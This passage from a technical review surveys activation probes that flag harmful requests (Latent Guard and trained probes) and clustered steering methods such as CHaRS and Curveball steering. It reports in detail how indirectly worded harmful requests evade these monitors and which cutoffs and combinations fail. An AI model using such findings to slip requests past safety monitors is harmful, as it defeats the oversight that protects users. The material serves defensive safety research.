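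These tests match each direction with its own category, so they don't measure how many privacy violations the general direction would miss. For a rough estimate, suppose that one kind of harmful prompt and the harmless prompts form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread in every direction and centers 4 standard deviations apart. If each probe's cutoff is set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, a probe using the category's own direction catches 95 percent of the harmful ones. A general direction that has a cosine similarity of c with the category's own separates the centers by only 4c standard deviations, so it catches 90 percent of the harmful prompts if c is 0.9, but only 53 percent if c is 0.6.

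This loss would be hard to see in AUROC, which falls only from 0.998 to 0.955 when c is 0.6. The seven safety directions that Joad and colleagues measured typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with their average, and the model predicts 87 percent at that similarity. A single general direction should therefore work fairly well for most kinds of harm but miss many examples of an outlier such as privacy.

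### Latent Guard

Latent Guard is a prototype probe that Zhao and colleagues based on their finding that a model's activation at the end of a request mostly reflects its harmfulness. It checks whether that activation is closer to a cluster of harmful requests or a cluster of harmless ones. One way to calculate this is

score = cos(h, harmful centroid) − cos(h, harmless centroid)

where a higher score means that the request looks more harmful.

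Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Latent Guard correctly classified 75 percent of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's safeguards through persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3. They report that Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better across several kinds of jailbreak. The harmfulness signal also changed little when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, so Latent Guard could still work on a model that had stopped refusing them.

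The 75 percent figure measures only coverage, because every request in that test was harmful. Lowering a probe's cutoff can catch more of them, but it also flags more harmless requests.

### Three triggers on unfamiliar data

Kwon and colleagues tested Latent Guard as a trigger for steering when they developed ALTSTEER. They compared it with ALTSTEER's own trigger, which averages a request's alignment with the refusal vector across layers, and with the trigger from CAST, an earlier method, which applies a tuned threshold at one layer. They built Latent Guard's prototypes and ALTSTEER's direction from the same harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct and ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. They then tested all three triggers on mathematics problems and on harmful requests from two other datasets.

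CAST's trigger fired on many of the mathematics problems, which cut Llama's score on grade-school mathematics from 74.6 to 0.4 percent. Latent Guard failed to flag many harmful requests. Kwon and colleagues found that ALTSTEER's trigger separated harmful and harmless requests more consistently, but they show this with plots and give no miss rate for Latent Guard.

Even the trigger that did best in the comparison, the paper's own, caught only 76.5 percent of harmful requests in Llama and 80.6 percent in Qwen across the benchmarks. The published precision and accuracy imply that it fired on about 2 percent of harmless requests in Llama and 0.6 percent in Qwen. Using only the last layer raised the share caught in Llama to 88.8 percent but caused more false alarms. The trigger also measures how close the model is to refusing, so it probably misses many of the harmful requests that the model would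 answer, where a safeguard matters most.

The comparison doesn't show that storing one average was Latent Guard's problem. ALTSTEER's trigger is also a single direction made from averages, and it used the same reference examples. The two differ in which token and layers they read and where they place the cutoff, and any of these differences could explain why Latent Guard missed more.

### Several groups, or different data?

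At least two things could explain why Latent Guard misses harmful requests in the new datasets. The requests may belong to groups that lie far from the stored prototype. Or a different writing style may have shifted all the new requests, leaving the old cutoff in the wrong place. Moving the cutoff should correct for such a shift. If the missed requests instead belong to distant groups, a more flexible probe should catch many of them, provided its training data include examples of every group.

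The closest thing to a test comes from Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, who rebuilt Latent Guard for Gemma 4 31B and compared it with two trained probes. One is a linear probe on the last token of the request. The other is an attention probe, which reads the whole prompt and learns how much weight to give each token. Karne set every cutoff to flag 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts, then tested the probes on 647 harmful requests written in versions that differed only in how plainly they stated the harm. The shares caught were:

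| Probe | Indirect wording, model refuses | Indirect wording, model answers | Direct wording, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 28% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 35% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 68% |

With indirect wording, the three probes caught almost the same share of the requests that the model answers. A single prototype is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that Latent Guard misses these requests. With direct wording, the attention probe caught more than twice as many as Latent Guard. That comparison covers only 71 requests, and the attention probe was trained on 3,000 prompts, while Latent Guard used 200. The linear probe had the same training data as the attention probe but caught only 35 percent, which suggests that reading more of the prompt helped more than reweighting directions.

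Karne also measured the requests' positions along the harmfulness direction, in units of the standard deviation of harmless prompts. Requests that the model refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on the wording, and those it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5. Latent Guard's cutoff was 2.1. Refused requests scored lower when their wording was less direct, which looks more like gradual variation along one direction than a separate group.

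But moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. Even with a cutoff that flags 10 percent of harmless prompts, half of the indirectly worded requests that the model answers fall below it. These missed requests overlap with harmless prompts along this direction, so the simplest version of the shift explanation fails too. They could still form a group that differs from harmless prompts in some other direction. To test this, researchers could cluster half of the missed requests, add a prototype for each cluster, and check whether the new probe catches more of the other half without flagging more harmless prompts.

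Latent Guard still did better than Llama Guard 3 in Karne's experiment, though at a much lower level. It caught 24 percent of the indirectly worded requests that the model answers, while Llama Guard 3 caught 4 percent. Two other guard models that read only the text caught 47 and 55 percent.

### Storing more than one prototype

Classifying by the nearest average is much older than language models, but its modern form comes from research on learning from a few examples. In 2017, Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced prototypical networks, which learn to represent images so that each class lies close to its own mean. This works well if training can pull each class into one cluster, but a probe for a finished language model has to use the activations as they are, whether or not they form one cluster per class.

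Infinite mixture prototypes, which Allen and colleagues introduced in 2019, let each class have several clusters. The method starts a new cluster when an example is too far from all the existing ones, so the data determine how many there are. It improved accuracy by 25 percentage points over prototypical networks when each class was an alphabet of many different characters. On standard tests with simpler classes, it did about as well or better.

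A probe for harmfulness could work the same way, with prototypes for violence, fraud and privacy violations. It would label a request harmful if the nearest prototype was a harmful one. This would also work when harmful groups lie on opposite sides of the harmless examples.

However, splitting a class leaves fewer examples for each prototype. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful examples in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. Sampling error in a centroid of all 1,000 adds about 4 to its squared distance from a new example. If the class has twenty groups of 50, the error in each group's centroid adds about 82. If a harmful group's center is 4 units from the harmless centroid, that separation adds only 16 to the squared distance between a new member and the harmless centroid. Most new members of the group would then be closer to a harmless centroid built from 1,000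 examples than to their own prototype, and the probe would miss them.

This calculation is pessimistic because real activations don't vary equally in every dimension. If they vary mainly along about ten directions, as Reblitz-Richardson's measurements suggest, the error adds only 0.2. Reducing the number of dimensions before looking for groups can therefore make several prototypes practical, as long as the reduction doesn't remove the direction that distinguishes a rare group.

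Other recent monitors gain flexibility by using more of the model's layers. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) uses linear probes to select informative neurons in different layers, then combines them with learned weights for each layer. The detector beats the best open guard models on several benchmarks and generalizes better to new ones, with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. But it is compared only with guard models, so the results don't show how much of the gain a prototype probe would get from the same layers.

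### What wider coverage costs

Each extra prototype makes it more likely that a harmless request will land near a harmful one and be flagged. If 55 probes each flagged 1 percent of harmless requests independently, together they would flag about 42 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each could flag only about 1 in 5,500. Overlapping probes cause fewer false alarms but add less coverage.

Karne found a similar limit when combining seven monitors (Latent Guard, the two trained probes and four text guards). The test used 344 requests that the model refuses when they are worded bluntly but answers when they are worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them. Flagging a request whenever either of two monitors flagged it did not beat that result for any pair at the same 1 percent false alarm rate, and combining all seven was worse, with 184 misses. Averaging two monitors' scores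 helped in only one of 21 pairs, reducing the misses to 133.

Better training data helped more than combining monitors. Karne fine-tuned one of the text guards on harmful requests in all three wordings. The guard then caught 98 percent of new, indirectly worded harmful requests that the model answers, up from 24 percent. But it also flagged 16 percent of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from less than 1 percent, because only harmful training examples had such wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data reduced those false alarms to 1.1 percent, and the guard still caught 89 percent of the harmful requests.

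Karne didn't retrain any of the probes, but adding a prototype for indirectly worded harm could cause the same problem. A probe would probably also need a prototype for harmless requests with similar wording. Even this might not be enough for a question such as "How do I kill the noise from next door?" After training on both kinds of request, the text guard flagged 9 percent of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, up from 0.4 percent.

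## Does steering improve when the groups are kept apart?

A steering method can store several shifts and choose among them, or blend them, according to where each activation starts, just as a probe can store several prototypes for a class with several groups. The most developed such method is CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering), which Abdullaev and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

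### Steering as transport

CHaRS chooses its shifts using optimal transport, which is like finding the best way to move sand from several heaps into several holes. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each heap to each hole. The optimal plan has the smallest sum, over all routes, of the amount of sand times the squared distance it travels.

In steering, the heaps are activations that lack a behavior, and the holes are the places where activations that show it lie. Suppose each set forms one bell-shaped cloud, with centroid b̄ for the first and ā for the second. The cheapest map is then

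h′ = ā + A(h − b̄)

where the matrix A stretches or squeezes the first cloud into the shape of the second. If the good activations are half as spread out in every direction, for example, A halves each activation's distance from the centroid. If the clouds already have the same shape, A changes nothing, and the map reduces to h + v, which is ordinary mean-difference steering at strength 1. Moving activations as little as possible should also disturb whatever else they represent as little as possible, although a short move in one direction can matter more to the model than a long move in another.

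### From one shift to many

CHaRS treats each set of activations as a mixture of K bell-shaped clouds. It finds them with k-means, which sorts points into K clusters so that each point is closest to the centroid of its own cluster. This gives centroids b₁, b₂, and so on for the neutral examples, and a₁, a₂, and so on for the good examples.

Next, CHaRS matches the clusters using optimal transport, which penalizes moving from neutral cluster i to good cluster j by the squared distance between their centroids. The resulting plan is a table whose entries Pᵢⱼ give the share of all activations that go from cluster i to cluster j. The entries for each neutral cluster sum to its share of the neutral examples, and those for each good cluster sum to its share of the good examples. CHaRS also adds a term that favors spreading the matches out. This makes the plan quick to compute, but if the term is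 strong, every neutral cluster goes partly to every good cluster.

To steer an activation h, CHaRS measures how close it is to each neutral centroid:

k(h, bᵢ) = exp(−‖h − bᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

This number, the kernel weight, is 1 at the centroid and falls toward 0 with distance, and σ sets how fast it falls. The steered activation is

h′ = h + α Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(h)(aⱼ − bᵢ)

with weights

wᵢⱼ(h) = Pᵢⱼ k(h, bᵢ) / Σₚq Pₚq k(h, bₚ)

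The denominator makes the weights add up to 1, so each activation gets a weighted average of all the cluster-to-cluster shifts. Shifts that start nearby and that the plan uses heavily get more weight. With one cluster on each side, the formula gives v.

An invented example shows how keeping the groups apart can help. Suppose a model's replies are too long for simple questions and too short for complex ones. Activations for the usual replies cluster at (0,0) for simple questions and (10,0) for complex ones, and those for the good replies cluster at (0,−4) and (10,4). The usual and good replies both average (5,0), so v is zero and ordinary steering does nothing. The squared distance between usual and good clusters is 16 for the same kind of question and 116 for different kinds, so a sharp plan keeps the two kinds apart. Steering with a narrow kernel then shifts activations near (0,0) by (0,−4)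 and those near (10,0) by (0,4).

### Two good answers to one request

CHaRS works in this example because an activation's starting point shows which shift it needs. The dog owner's request for a sedative is different, because either a refusal or a redirection would be a good reply. Put the compliant replies in one cluster at (0,0), with equal numbers of refusals at (4,0) and redirections at (0,4). The plan has to send half of the neutral cluster to each. Since there is only one starting cluster, the same kernel weight appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves

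shift = ½(4,0) + ½(0,4) = (2,2)

This is exactly the ordinary mean difference, and at strength 1 it leads to the same point between the groups.

The published version of CHaRS uses the same number of clusters for good and compliant replies, so with two clusters of good replies, k-means would also divide the compliant replies in two. If it divided them by topic, each half could still be as far from the refusals as from the redirections, and the plan would again split each half evenly between them. Adding clusters would then only repeat the problem within each topic.

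If the cut instead left one half slightly closer to the refusals, a sharp plan would send that half to the refusals and the other half to the redirections. The steered activations could then land in real groups, but incidental wording might determine whether a user got a refusal or a redirection.

Abdullaev and colleagues clustered Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of harmful instructions. The ten clusters, which they labeled by hand, are kinds of request, such as "Deception & misinformation" and "Theft & fraud planning". Some of the grouping may come from phrasing, since all the examples listed for one cluster begin with "Outline" and those for another begin with "Develop" or "Design". The activations were recorded before the model began to reply, so the clusters can't directly show whether it would refuse or redirect.

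### Toxicity and image styles

To reduce toxic text, Abdullaev and colleagues steered three models at every layer in turn, fitting each layer's shifts after steering the layers before it. The models continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing toxicity. The comparison was with Linear-AcT, an earlier transport method that shifts and rescales each coordinate of an activation separately. A classifier and a language model judge each measured the share of toxic continuations:

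| Model | Measured by | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Classifier | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Judge | 10.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Classifier | 4.8% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Judge | 14.6% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Classifier | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Judge | 10.3% | 6.1% | 5.0% |

CHaRS left 19 to 43 percent less toxicity than Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT left 7 to 77 toxic continuations per 1,000, and CHaRS left 1 to 29 fewer. The side effects were small. Scores on MMLU fell by up to 1.1 points more than with Linear-AcT, and all three models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

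The researchers also steered FLUX.1, an image generator, toward a cyberpunk style and a sketch style. They showed 44 people pairs of images, one made with CHaRS and one with Linear-AcT. People chose the CHaRS image as the better match for the style in 79 percent of comparisons for sketch but only 54 percent for cyberpunk. They also chose it as the better match for the caption in 63 and 60 percent.

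In tests on refusal, CHaRS had a somewhat stronger effect than the ordinary mean difference, after the researchers tried up to fifteen different numbers of clusters. The toxicity and image experiments didn't compare CHaRS with the ordinary mean difference, so we can't tell from them how much the clusters contribute.

### The shifts average back to the mean difference

An independent test provides the missing comparison for toxicity. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, first proves a fact that limits every method of this type. Let pᵢ be the share of neutral examples in cluster i, and let Dᵢ be the average shift that the plan assigns to that cluster. Then, whatever the plan,

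Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = v

Every good cluster receives exactly its share, so the destinations average to the overall good mean ā. Likewise, the starting points average to the neutral mean b̄, so the average shift is ā − b̄, which is v. In the example of simple and complex questions, the two shifts (0,−4) and (0,4) average to zero, and v is also zero.

The plan therefore only divides v among the clusters. If wᵢ(h) is the total weight that an activation gives to shifts from cluster i, its own shift differs from v by

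Σᵢ (wᵢ(h) − pᵢ)Dᵢ

An activation gets something other than the mean difference only if its weights differ from the cluster sizes.

High dimensions make this difficult. Suppose the simple and complex questions form round clouds in 1,600 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 along each dimension. A typical activation from the first cloud is 40 units from its own centroid and 41.2 units from the other. The released CHaRS code divides squared distances by a typical squared distance, so the two kernel weights differ by only about 6 percent. Steering then moves the activation about 0.12 units in the right direction, but it needs to move 4. A kernel ten times narrower would increase the movement to about 1.2 units.

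Makarov measured the same effect in Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B. With the code's default settings, a typical token's largest kernel weight was only 1.11 to 1.29 times its smallest, and the average push differed from the mean difference by less than 3 percent of its length. At one layer and a steering strength of 2, the two methods produced identical text for about half the prompts.

Makarov also ran the original code at every layer. In all eight planned comparisons, CHaRS matched mean-difference steering to within 10 percent on toxicity and 2 percent on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another model. CHaRS's published advantage over Linear-AcT on Gemma did not reappear either. The larger published advantages on Llama and Qwen remain unchecked.

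### A sharper version

A clustered method can still beat the mean difference if it distinguishes more strongly between activations. Makarov built a version that clusters individual tokens instead of averages over whole texts, with 32 clusters, a sharp plan and a narrow kernel. At a steering strength of 3, this version left 39 percent less toxicity than the mean difference did in Gemma, and 61 percent less in Granite.

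Most of the reduction in toxicity still came from the mean difference. Out of 3,000 continuations of toxic prompts, about 465 were toxic in unsteered Gemma, 50 with the mean difference and 26 with the sharper version. In Granite, the numbers were about 615, 128 and 30. At a steering strength of 1, the two methods did not differ significantly. The sharper version's advantage also appeared with two other toxicity classifiers in Granite, but with only one of them in Gemma.

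The sharper version also made text less natural at the same steering strength, mainly in Granite, where perplexity was 17 percent higher. But the mean difference needs a greater strength to reach the same low toxicity. At equal toxicity, the sharper version's perplexity was lower by 7 percent in Gemma and 12.5 percent in Granite.

It's unclear whether keeping the groups apart caused the improvement Makarov found. A control that used the same clusters and the same plan, but gave almost every token the same push, left about 30 percent less toxicity than the mean difference did in both models. Much of the gain, especially in Gemma, may therefore come from finding a better single vector. Makarov also didn't test whether toxic activations form distinct groups.

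The settings also matter a lot. When Makarov changed only the plan, using the stronger blurring from the original code, the sharper version produced broken text at a strength of 3.

### Choosing a single shift

Blending shifts can put an activation back between groups. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one shift at a time. It clusters the activations inside individual attention heads and pairs each neutral cluster with exactly one good cluster, choosing the pairing whose shifts point in the most similar directions. One version then uses the shift that best aligns with the current activation, and another uses the shift belonging to the nearest cluster. *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats reasoning as a combination of several strategies, each with its own prototype.

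Wang and colleagues' main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each method by multiplying the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful but gives no information. The better version of IDEEA raised this score by an average of 34 percent relative to no steering, across six models with up to 9 billion parameters. Inference-Time Intervention, which uses one mean difference per head, raised it by 16 percent.

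About half of that 34 percent comes from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from 0.28 to 0.57. Across the other five models, the average gains were about 20 percent for IDEEA and 6 percent for the single mean difference. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the single mean difference scored slightly higher than IDEEA.

Wang and colleagues suggest that truthfulness includes confident assertions, careful hedges and refusals, and that steering along a single direction tends to make chat models refuse. Their figures for Llama 2 only partly fit this explanation. The model refused 37 percent of questions without steering, 31 percent with Inference-Time Intervention and 8 percent with IDEEA, so the single-direction method also reduced refusals, but by much less than IDEEA did.

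The method of Panickssery and colleagues, which adds one mean difference at one layer, reduced refusals to 15 percent and scored 0.76 overall, close to IDEEA's 0.79. Where a method steers may therefore matter as much in this model as how many directions it uses.

The clusters may also not be natural groups. When the researchers dropped the fixed pairing and used silhouette scores to choose the number of clusters for each head, results were worse in all six models than with a fixed number.

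### Steering along a curve

If representations of good behavior lie along a curve, the right steering vector changes gradually with the starting activation, so dividing activations into clusters gives only a rough approximation. *Curveball Steering* handles curves by changing coordinates before averaging.

The method uses kernel PCA (principal component analysis), which adds new coordinates, in this case products of two or three of the original ones, and then finds principal components. A straight line in the new coordinates can be a curve in the original ones. The method keeps 20 components, computes the mean of each class in this space, and takes the direction z from the neutral mean to the good mean.

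During generation, it converts each activation to the new coordinates, moves it along z and converts the result back. The conversion loses whatever the 20 components don't represent, so the method adds the lost part back at the end. Writing φ for the conversion and φ⁻¹ for the approximate return, the whole procedure is

h′ = h + φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) − φ⁻¹(φ(h))

Because φ and the map back are nonlinear, the direction and size of the change depend on the activation h. If both were linear, the last two terms would differ by the same vector for every activation, and this would be ordinary steering.

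The change of coordinates can help when good groups cancel out in the average. Take good groups at x = 4 and x = −4, with neutral examples at 0, and add x² as a second coordinate. The good groups move to (4,16) and (−4,16), so their mean is (0,16), which now differs from the neutral mean of (0,0). But this mean still averages two groups, and no activation can match it, because x² must be 0 when x is 0.

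The result depends on how the steered point is converted back into an activation. One of the paper's two methods takes a weighted average of stored activations, with more weight on those nearest the target point. If the weighting has a width of 2, an activation that starts at x = 1 ends up near x = 4, inside the right-hand group. One that starts at exactly 0 is equally close to both groups, so their contributions to the average cancel and it stays at 0. Curveball steering can therefore use an activation's starting position to move it into one of the groups, but only if that position is closer to one group than the other.

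### Evidence for curves and clusters

The paper's main evidence for curvature is weaker than it appears. A separate network compresses activations into a few coordinates. The paper then divides the length of the shortest path between two points by the straight-line distance between them, and treats ratios well above 1 as evidence that the space is curved. But it measures the path in the units of activation space and the straight line in the compressed coordinates, so a perfectly flat space would also give a ratio of 5 if the network had shrunk everything to a fifth of its size.

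The evidence for clusters comes mainly from corrigibility in Llama 3.2 1B, the behavior whose individual shifts were multimodal. The researchers also used k-means to cluster the examples that lacked the behavior, then computed a mean-difference vector for each cluster. These vectors pointed well away from the overall vector and formed distinct groups, though k-means splits data into clusters even when the data form a single group.

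But the method did worse than a straight vector on corrigibility in that model. The full results compare the two for eight behaviors. The first four rows show the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer, and the other rows show the increase in a language model judge's score out of 100.

| Behavior | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5 mini, curved | Phi-3.5 mini, straight |
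|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

In Llama, curved steering did better than straight steering on four behaviors and worse on four, by a large margin for humor and rudeness. In Phi, it did better on six, the same on one and worse on one. Some of the improvements in Phi may reflect a weak baseline, since the straight vector barely changed any of the multiple-choice answers. The straight vector of Panickssery and colleagues had a much larger effect on corrigibility, although in a larger model.

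The length of the curved shifts may help predict where the method works. In Llama, examples that had farther to travel tended to get longer shifts for power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, the three behaviors with the largest gains (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54). The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility and between about 0 and 0.14 for the other four behaviors. The pattern comes from only eight behaviors in one small model, but a researcher could check this correlation before deciding whether to use curved steering.

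### Steering toward a chosen group

Researchers can also choose the group in advance, as in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*. A small network summarizes GPT-OSS-20B's activations up to each point as 128 numbers, and learns to predict each summary from the one before. K-means sorts the summaries into 64 clusters, and another language model names each cluster after reading typical passages from it. To steer, the researchers nudge the model's activation in a direction that makes its summary more similar to the center of the chosen cluster.

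When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the unsteered model added them one at a time. Steering toward a cluster named "known formula retrieval" made it use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead. In a larger test, steering toward a cluster for resolving ambiguity produced the intended behavior on 30 of 33 prompts. Steering with sparse autoencoder features produced it on only 20, even after more tuning. The test didn't include a mean-difference vector built from the same cluster, so part of the advantage could come from choosing a good target rather than from the steering method.

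When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 61, the model always used the formula, and no steering made it add them one by one. The researchers conclude that steering can shift a model between approaches that are already plausible for a prompt but can't create a new one.

These clusters are phases of reasoning, not values, but the same approach could apply to refusals and redirections. A developer who wanted redirections would choose that group's center, which is still an average, but of only one kind of reply. With labeled examples, the developer could skip clustering and compute the mean-difference vector for redirections alone, which is (0,4). ALTSTEER's vector for alternatives follows a similar principle, and its schedule moves from refusing to redirecting within a single reply.

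A fixed choice won't suit every request, so the developer would also need a rule for choosing, such as choosing by the user's task, as in the experiments of Maskey and colleagues. The rule has to include a judgment about which of the good replies is better, which none of the clustering methods can derive from distances between activations.

### What the extra machinery costs

CHaRS adds little computing time. On 100 harmless prompts, Qwen2.5 7B took 5.34 seconds with CHaRS and 5.31 seconds with a single vector. Curveball steering needs more computation because it compares each new activation with all the stored ones, typically 1,500 to 2,000. If an activation has 2,000 numbers, one round of comparisons takes up to 4 million multiplications. That is far more than adding a vector requires, but small compared with the roughly one billion multiplications that a billion-parameter model performs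 for each token.

Keeping the groups apart takes more data and tuning than averaging them. The Curveball experiments used between about 5,700 and 9,800 examples per behavior, while Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. A clustered method also requires choosing the number of clusters, the sharpness of the plan and the width of the kernel, and a poor combination can ruin the text. Giving each cluster its own spread should describe the data better, but it brought no improvement in Abdullaev and colleagues' experiments, possibly because there were too few examples to estimate each spread.

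It is also unclear which models would benefit. Makarov tested models with 2 billion parameters, and the Curveball experiments used models with at most 4 billion. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* found that the benefit of filtering examples by cluster varied between models. On average, the filtered vectors did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the search over layers and strengths was unrestricted, and slightly better when it was restricted. The plain mean difference is therefore a sensible first choice for a new model, and a clustered method is worth trying if the plain vector works well on some kinds of request and badly on others.

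## How can real groups be told from groups the analysis creates?

Clustered steering methods often rely on k-means, which divides activations into however many clusters the researcher requests, even if the activations form a single cloud. Other common evidence for groups, such as plots and silhouette scores, can also look convincing when there is only one group.

### Cutting one cloud in two

Take a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. K-means with two clusters cuts it at zero. The center of the right half is the average of the positive values,

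∫₀^∞ 2xφ(x) dx = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

where φ is the density of the bell curve, and the center of the left half is −0.80. If the variance along the cloud's longest direction is λ, the centers lie at ±√(2λ/π), as *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) shows. The data are densest exactly halfway between these two centers.

Clusters like these can give steering vectors that point in different directions. Suppose the neutral activations form one cloud around (0,0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the good ones form an identical cloud around (0,2). Adding (0,2) to every neutral activation would move the first cloud onto the second. K-means cuts the neutral cloud into halves with centers at (−2.4,0) and (2.4,0). The vectors from these centers to the good centroid are (2.4,2) and (−2.4,2), which have a cosine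 similarity of −0.18. An arbitrary cut produced this difference, which could be mistaken for two different ways of reaching the behavior.

Abdullaev and colleagues don't rule out such arbitrary cuts. Their evidence for clusters is a set of plots colored by k-means cluster and labels they wrote after seeing the clusters. They also found no clear relation between the number of clusters and how well CHaRS worked.

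Filtering can also create a gap between groups. Perin and colleagues discard replies that don't match the intended behavior, which is sensible when building a vector. But a researcher who keeps only clear refusals and clear redirections removes any replies in between before the search for groups begins.

Plotting activations along the line between two centroids can be even more misleading. When n points from one round cloud in d dimensions are split at random into equal halves, each point pulls the centroid of its own half slightly toward itself. This makes the halves appear about 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart along the line joining the centroids. With 500 points in 4,096 dimensions, the gap is 5.7 standard deviations, enough for two clearly separate peaks. It disappears when new points are plotted on the same line. The gap would also be much smaller if the activations varied mainly along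 a few directions, about 0.3 standard deviations for ten directions.

### What pictures and distances can hide

Researchers often look for groups with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping near neighbors together as far as possible. It gives each pair of points a weight of

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

and divides by the sum of the weights between point i and all the others. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), so the picture stays the same.

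Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that any t-SNE picture of well-separated clusters could also come from data whose clusters are barely separated. This can easily happen in high dimensions, where random variation adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. They also took 200 points at equal distances from one another and produced very different pictures by changing those distances by about 1 percent.

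t-SNE can also hide real groups. In one experiment, adding a single point at the mean of two real clusters made the clusters disappear from the plot. A researcher who includes the centroid in a t-SNE plot to see whether it falls between groups may therefore hide those groups.

A single round cloud in many dimensions has an empty region around its centroid, so finding one isn't evidence of separate groups. In a standard normal cloud with 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance from the mean is a sum of 4,096 squares that each average 1, so nearly every point lies about 64 units away. The cloud is densest at its mean, but the region near the mean has so little volume that points almost never fall there.

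Language model activations seem to behave similarly. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) finds that their lengths fall in a narrow range in three models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports the same pattern but notes that a few very large coordinates that stay roughly constant across inputs can dominate the length. Distances from the mean are more informative, because subtracting the mean largely removes these near-constant values.

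Silhouette scores also depend heavily on the number of dimensions. In one dimension, the two halves of a single normal distribution have an average score of about 0.55, higher than the 0.45 that *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports for grouping by task. In 4,096 dimensions, two real groups that each form a round cloud, with centers 4 standard deviations apart, would score only about 0.001. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a single group would score in the same space.

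### When two groups make two peaks

Two equal groups have separate peaks only if their centers are more than 2 standard deviations apart, and the curvature of their combined density shows why. Put the groups at −a and a, each with standard deviation 1, so that the density is

f(x) = ½φ(x + a) + ½φ(x − a)

The curvature at the midpoint is

f″(0) = (a² − 1)φ(a)

The density dips at the midpoint if its curvature there is positive, which happens only when a is greater than 1. In several dimensions, the same rule applies along the line joining the centers if both clouds are round and equally spread out.

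Groups of unequal size must be farther apart than equal ones to produce two peaks, because the tail of the larger group can hide the smaller one. A 90–10 mixture has two peaks only when the centers are more than about 3.3 standard deviations apart, and a 99–1 mixture only beyond about 4.1. If the groups have different shapes, there can also be more peaks than groups. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) gives an example in which two groups in two dimensions produce three peaks, one of them far from both centers.

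A test that finds two kinds of reply therefore doesn't answer the question about averaging unless it also finds a gap.

### Testing for a gap

Hartigan's dip test looks for more than one peak in a set of numbers. It uses the cumulative distribution Fₙ, which gives the share of examples at or below each value. When there is one peak, this curve bends upward before the peak and downward after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between Fₙ and the closest curve G of that shape:

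D = min over G of (max over x of |Fₙ(x) − G(x)|)

*critband* (2026), a paper on software for finding peaks, notes that the dip test needs no choice of smoothing. The test also doesn't assume a bell shape, so a single group that is skewed or has long tails shouldn't be mistaken for several. But the size of the dip depends on the number of examples, as *Z-Dip* (2025) explains, so researchers have to compare it with values for samples of the same size.

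The test works on one number per example, so the researcher must first project the activations onto a direction. *Steer-to-Detect* projects activations for human-written and machine-written text onto the mean direction of each class and finds a single peak in both. Groups at (4,0) and (0,4) would also show a single peak, because both centers project to 2.8 on their mean direction. The line from the refusals' centroid to the redirections' centroid is a better choice. Computing that line from half of the requests and testing the other half avoids the false gap that random splits produce.

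The dip test can miss groups of very different sizes. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) describes such a case, in which the dip test found no significant evidence of two peaks (p = 0.23) but Silverman's test did (p < 0.002). Silverman's test measures how much the data must be smoothed to leave a single peak. It would be a useful second check for a model like Llama, whose hard refusals can greatly outnumber its redirections.

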